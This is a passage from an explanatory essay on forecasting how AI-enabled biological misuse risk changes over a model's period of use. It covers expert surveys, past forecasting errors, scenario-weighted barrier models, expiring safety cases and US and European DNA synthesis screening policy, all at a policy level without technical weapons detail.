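These two answers are hard to reconcile. Half of all non-experts succeeding in a laboratory would be much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on written questions, yet it produced the lower estimate. Medians from 46 people are noisy, so the gap may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely much on the exact figures.

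Experts also estimated the effect of safeguards in the scenario where half of non-experts succeed. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the starting level, when they assumed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Those protections included keeping the weights of frontier models closed, so the lower estimate doesn't apply to an open-weight model.

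Most participants in the survey expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio compared them and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants had expected.

TIME reported the study as showing that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier, but the experts had not said this. Their 1.5% estimate was for a situation that most of them thought was years away. On learning that it had arrived, they might have raised their estimate of the risk or decided that the test mattered less than they had assumed.

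A later survey suggests that people did the latter, or had not noticed the test result. After August 2025, Parry and colleagues asked a different panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. This panel had overestimated the novices in the laboratory trial. After seeing the trial results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

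### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 national security specialists, and 85 replied. The median estimated probability of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths was 10% within five years and 20% within ten (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey and found that none of the biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks in its questions had happened in nearly two decades. They judged the experts' predictions to have been poor.

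A decade without an attack is weak evidence against a forecast of 20%, because that forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack. The average estimates were higher, between 29% and 40% over ten years for each of the four kinds of attack. If the four risks were independent, those averages would imply about a 20% chance of a decade with no attack of any kind. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, so the forecasts were probably too high, but we cannot tell by how much from the absence of attacks.

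The survey's question about new nuclear-armed states is a better test. The median forecast was six within 20 years, and only three of the 63 people who answered expected fewer than two. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and no other country has acquired one since.

Booker and colleagues trace part of the problem to how Lugar's staff ran the survey. Respondents gave single numbers, without ranges or reasons, so nobody can work out where their thinking went wrong. An unusually large number chose a figure in the fifties, probably 50% in many cases, which people often give when they don't know. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which implies no added risk in the second five years.

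Lugar wanted the survey to draw attention to the spread of weapons and wrote that it was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cite it, and they class 105 of them as uncritical.

### What to learn from the errors

A model passed a virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in a laboratory, how many countries would build nuclear weapons and probably how likely attacks were. These errors run in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix them all. An assessor who knew only about the virology test might assume that experts always underestimate the risk, which is the opposite of what they might assume from the Lugar survey alone.

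The virology error shows why it helps to measure what models can already do before asking people to predict when they will do it. The Lugar survey suggests that it is better to ask about barriers than attacks, because barriers can change measurably from year to year, while attacks are so rare that a bad forecast can go uncorrected for decades.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them, and neither specialists nor general forecasters are clearly better. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament in which the probability that a pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity within a five-year period was more than twice as high among biological risk experts as among superforecasters. Only seven of those experts completed the final survey. Superforecasters came closest to predicting the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, but like everyone else, they had predicted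 the wrong date for the virology test.

### Six steps

These steps turn a snapshot assessment into a projection:

1. List the barriers on one pathway, meaning one route from intent to an attack by one kind of attacker. Estimate the chance of passing each barrier for someone who has passed the earlier ones. The National Academies' 2018 table of bottlenecks is a useful starting point for the technical obstacles.
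2. Set the period of use. For a hosted model, this can be the time until the next review plus the time needed to restrict the model. For an open-weight model, it lasts until people stop using the model, which nobody knows in advance, so the assessor should try several lengths.
3. Find a measured trend for each barrier. Where nobody has measured one, use a range and give the reasons for both ends.
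4. Add planned strengthening, such as a new law, from the date it takes effect and in proportion to the chance that it will.
5. Vary AI progress together with the barriers that depend on it.
6. Set a date on which the assessment expires, and name the events that would trigger a new one sooner.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong because an assessor who varies the forecasts separately can underestimate the risk even if each forecast is right. Suppose that new software has a 50% chance of multiplying an old model's uplift by four and a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged, and that the same is true of laboratory automation. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that uplift rises sixteenfold, and uplift is multiplied by 6.25 on average. But if fast AI progress brings both fourfold increases and slow progress brings neither, the chance of a sixteenfold rise is 50% and the average multiplier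 is 8.5.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation means measuring a barrier on several dates, estimating how fast it changes and assuming that it will continue to change at that rate. In the earlier five-year example, the chance of managing the laboratory work starts at 0.01 and doubles every year, so in year t it is

laboratory chance = 0.01 × 2^(t − 1)

Doubling the chance each year gives 0.16 in year five, 0.64 in year seven and 1.28 in year eight. The last figure is impossible because a chance cannot exceed 1. The trend must slow before then, but the formula does not show when. An assessor could instead double the odds each year, which gives a chance of about 0.56 in year eight. This keeps the result below 1, but the assessor is still guessing the shape of the curve.

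Measurement error can also create a false trend or hide a real one. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 5 of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks. If a second trial of the same size had 10 successes a year later, the success rate would appear to have doubled, but the 95% interval for the change would run from about 0.7 times to 5.6 times. The barrier might have fallen much faster than it seemed, or it might have risen. Two small trials therefore cannot provide a yearly rate reliable enough to project over five years.

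Prices are easier to track. Anyone can record each month what cloud laboratories sell, what it costs and how long delivery takes. But halving the price of a service does not double a novice's chance of success, so an assessor still has to judge how price and success are related. Old price trends are also easy to repeat without checking, as with the 2009 figure for made-to-order DNA.

If nobody has measured a trend, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a precise rate, and the assessor can check whether the risk would be tolerable even at the worst end of that range.

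### Watching leading indicators

A leading indicator is something people can observe before a barrier falls. Unlike a trend, it can warn of a sudden change. For laboratory skill, an indicator might be a cloud laboratory offering a new category of work, staff having to step in less often during automated experiments, or outsiders completing a harmless version of a difficult procedure in a test.

An assessor should not convert a model's test score directly into a lower estimate of the laboratory barrier. Experts estimated that the risk of an epidemic would be five times higher if a model matched the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet o3, which had already done so, was among the models that gave novices no clear benefit at the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

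An indicator is also useless unless someone checks it, and showing that o3 had crossed this threshold required a new study with human virologists.

Publishing an indicator can also create risks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results on novices using AI might draw attention to the falling knowledge barrier. They published anyway, reasoning that withholding the results would leave those responsible for biosecurity without early evidence and make safeguards harder to prepare.

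### Three scenarios for the five-year example

Scenarios are useful when an assessor can describe several plausible futures but cannot tell which will happen. In the example, the AI model raises the knowledge chance from 0.2 to 0.8 and the acquisition chance is 0.5, so the chance of success that the model adds in any year is

(0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 × laboratory chance = 0.3 × laboratory chance

In the first scenario, the barriers stay constant. In the second, the chance of success in the laboratory doubles every year. The third has the same doubling, but stricter checks on buyers halve the chance of successful acquisition from year three. The figures show how much the model adds to the expected number of successes, assuming one attempt a year.

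| Year | Flat barriers | Laboratory chance doubles | Doubles, with acquisition halved from year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| Total | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.051 |

Suppose the assessor gives these scenarios weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected total is

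0.5 × 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.093 + 0.2 × 0.051 = 0.0456

This is three times the 0.015 that a snapshot assessment would give, even though the assessor thinks flat barriers are as likely as the other two scenarios combined. Other weights give different answers:

| Weight on flat barriers | Weight on doubling | Weight on doubling with stricter checks | Expected total | Compared with snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
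| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0207 | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0264 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0372 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0456 | 3.0 times |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0648 | 4.3 times |

Moving a tenth of the weight from flat barriers to unchecked doubling adds 0.0078, about half the snapshot total, and two careful assessors could easily differ by that much.

People who disagree about the weights may still agree on the decision. Suppose a developer will accept a total of up to 0.03 and keeps the weights on the two doubling scenarios in a ratio of three to two. The expected total stays within that limit only if the weight on flat barriers is at least about 0.75. The developer can then ask whether it is at least 75% confident that laboratory work will not become easier, which is simpler than defending three exact weights.

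The length of the period of use can matter more than the weights. If the laboratory chance doubled once more, the model would add 0.096 in year six, more than in the previous five years combined. A five-year total could therefore miss most of the risk from an open-weight model that people use for six or seven years. If a better open model replaced it after three years, the total with unchecked doubling would be only 0.021, but the risk from AI as a whole would not have fallen, because attackers would be using the newer model.

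Starting the stricter checks in year five instead of year three would raise the total in the last scenario from 0.051 to 0.069. Starting them in year one would lower it only to 0.0465, because the model adds little in the first two years. A government in this example therefore has some time to introduce the checks, as long as it does so before the laboratory work becomes easy.

Scenarios can mislead by leaving out possibilities. These three don't include stricter checks with a flat laboratory barrier, which would give 0.0105. Adding that scenario would hardly change the result, but omitting one in which the laboratory chance jumped to 0.3 in year two would make a large difference. Readers can also mistake weights in a table for measurements, so an assessor should publish the reasons for them and show the result with other weights.

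### Safety cases that expire

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. In a dynamic safety case, someone keeps the evidence for each claim up to date, and the argument no longer holds if a claim stops being true. For an AI model, one claim might be that untrained people cannot get a certain kind of laboratory work done through commercial services.

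A developer can use the worked example to set an expiry condition for its safety case. Suppose the developer will tolerate an increase of up to 0.01 in the chance of success per attempt. The model adds 0.3 times the laboratory chance, so the increase reaches this limit when the laboratory chance is about 0.033. If the laboratory chance doubles yearly, it will be 0.02 in year two and 0.04 in year three, so the safety case should expire by the end of year two.

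The trigger for an earlier review should be lower than 0.033, because measuring the barrier and restricting the model take time. If they take six months and the barrier falls at the same rate, the laboratory chance will rise by a factor of about 1.4 before the restrictions start, so the trigger should be about 0.024. A developer that reviews its models every six months, as OpenAI does for its most capable ones, needs to add the time between reviews to this delay.

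A trigger has to name something people can observe. "Laboratory work becomes significantly easier" is too vague, because a developer under commercial pressure could argue that the change was not yet significant. A better trigger would be met when more than a stated share of novices complete a harmless test procedure through a service open to the public. The safety case should also state who will run the test and what the developer will do if the trigger is met.

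For an open-weight model, expiry has much less effect, because people will still have the weights. When the model is published, its safety case therefore has to hold for the whole period of use, including in scenarios where barriers fall quickly.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In step 4, an assessor could include, for example, the planned strengthening of DNA order screening, in which suppliers check what a customer wants to buy and who the customer is. For years most of this screening was voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes that responsible suppliers bear the cost of screening but can lose orders to those that skip it.

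The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen their orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, until about October 2027.

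Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency responsible, would have enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supported screening but called it only one measure among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

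The policy does not directly cover buyers without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap and already has draft legislation to do so. A Senate bill introduced on 29 January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). California is considering a similar requirement.

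The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed an open letter calling for a federal law that makes screening mandatory. The letter warns that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have historically kept people from obtaining biological weapons. These executives are in effect asking the government to strengthen screening because their own products may weaken those knowledge barriers.

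The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory, but the European Parliament and the member states have to approve it before it takes effect. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the American market.

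An assessor should not assume that the November policy halves every attacker's chance of acquisition, as in the example. The people of most concern may have no federal grant, so the policy affects them mainly if suppliers extend the same checks to all their customers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that they will. A law covering everyone would affect these people more directly, but it might not pass. The example's weights of 0.3 and 0.2 imply a 40% chance of stricter checks if laboratory work becomes easier, and an assessor could revise that figure as the bill advances or stalls.

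Screening also has to keep up with AI. Gammack warns that AI-designed sequences may be harder to detect by comparison with known threats. A US standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 so that suppliers would check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the promised guidance had not yet appeared. Screening therefore belongs in step 5 as well as step 4, because faster AI progress could weaken it at the same time as laboratory work becomes easier.

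### Does projection justify any fear?

A critic could object that projection lets an assessor block any model, because someone can always imagine a machine that will make laboratory work easy in five years, and nobody can prove that it won't exist. Past warnings give this objection some force. In 2008 a US commission warned that, "unless the world community acts decisively", a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). That condition made the warning harder to judge afterwards.

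The best protection is to require claims that people can check by a certain date. A claim should name the barrier, the people it applies to, the test that would settle it and the assessor's probability. For example, an assessor might give a 30% chance that at least a fifth of novices in a trial will complete a named harmless procedure through a commercial cloud laboratory by the end of 2028. "Automation will soon make weapons easy to build" would not qualify, because it gives no test, date or probability.

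The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* is an example of a precise forecasting question. It covers major outbreaks among people, animals or plants before 1 January 2030. Both accidents and attacks count, but the cause must be an engineered organism, and the organisers will rely on broad scientific consensus about its origin. Because such an outbreak is unlikely in any period of a few years, assessors would learn little about barriers from a "no" in 2030. They would learn faster from many smaller questions about prices, services and success rates.

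If an assessor publishes 20 such claims, each with a 30% probability, about six should come true. If 15 do, the assessor has been underestimating how quickly barriers fall, and if none do, the assessor has probably overestimated it. The claims need to be about reasonably separate developments. Otherwise, one advance in robotics could make a dozen of them come true together.

The same requirement applies to reassuring claims. An assessor who says that laboratory skill will protect the public should say until when, for whom and with what probability. If the assessor will not put a date on the claim, a developer should not rely on it when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.
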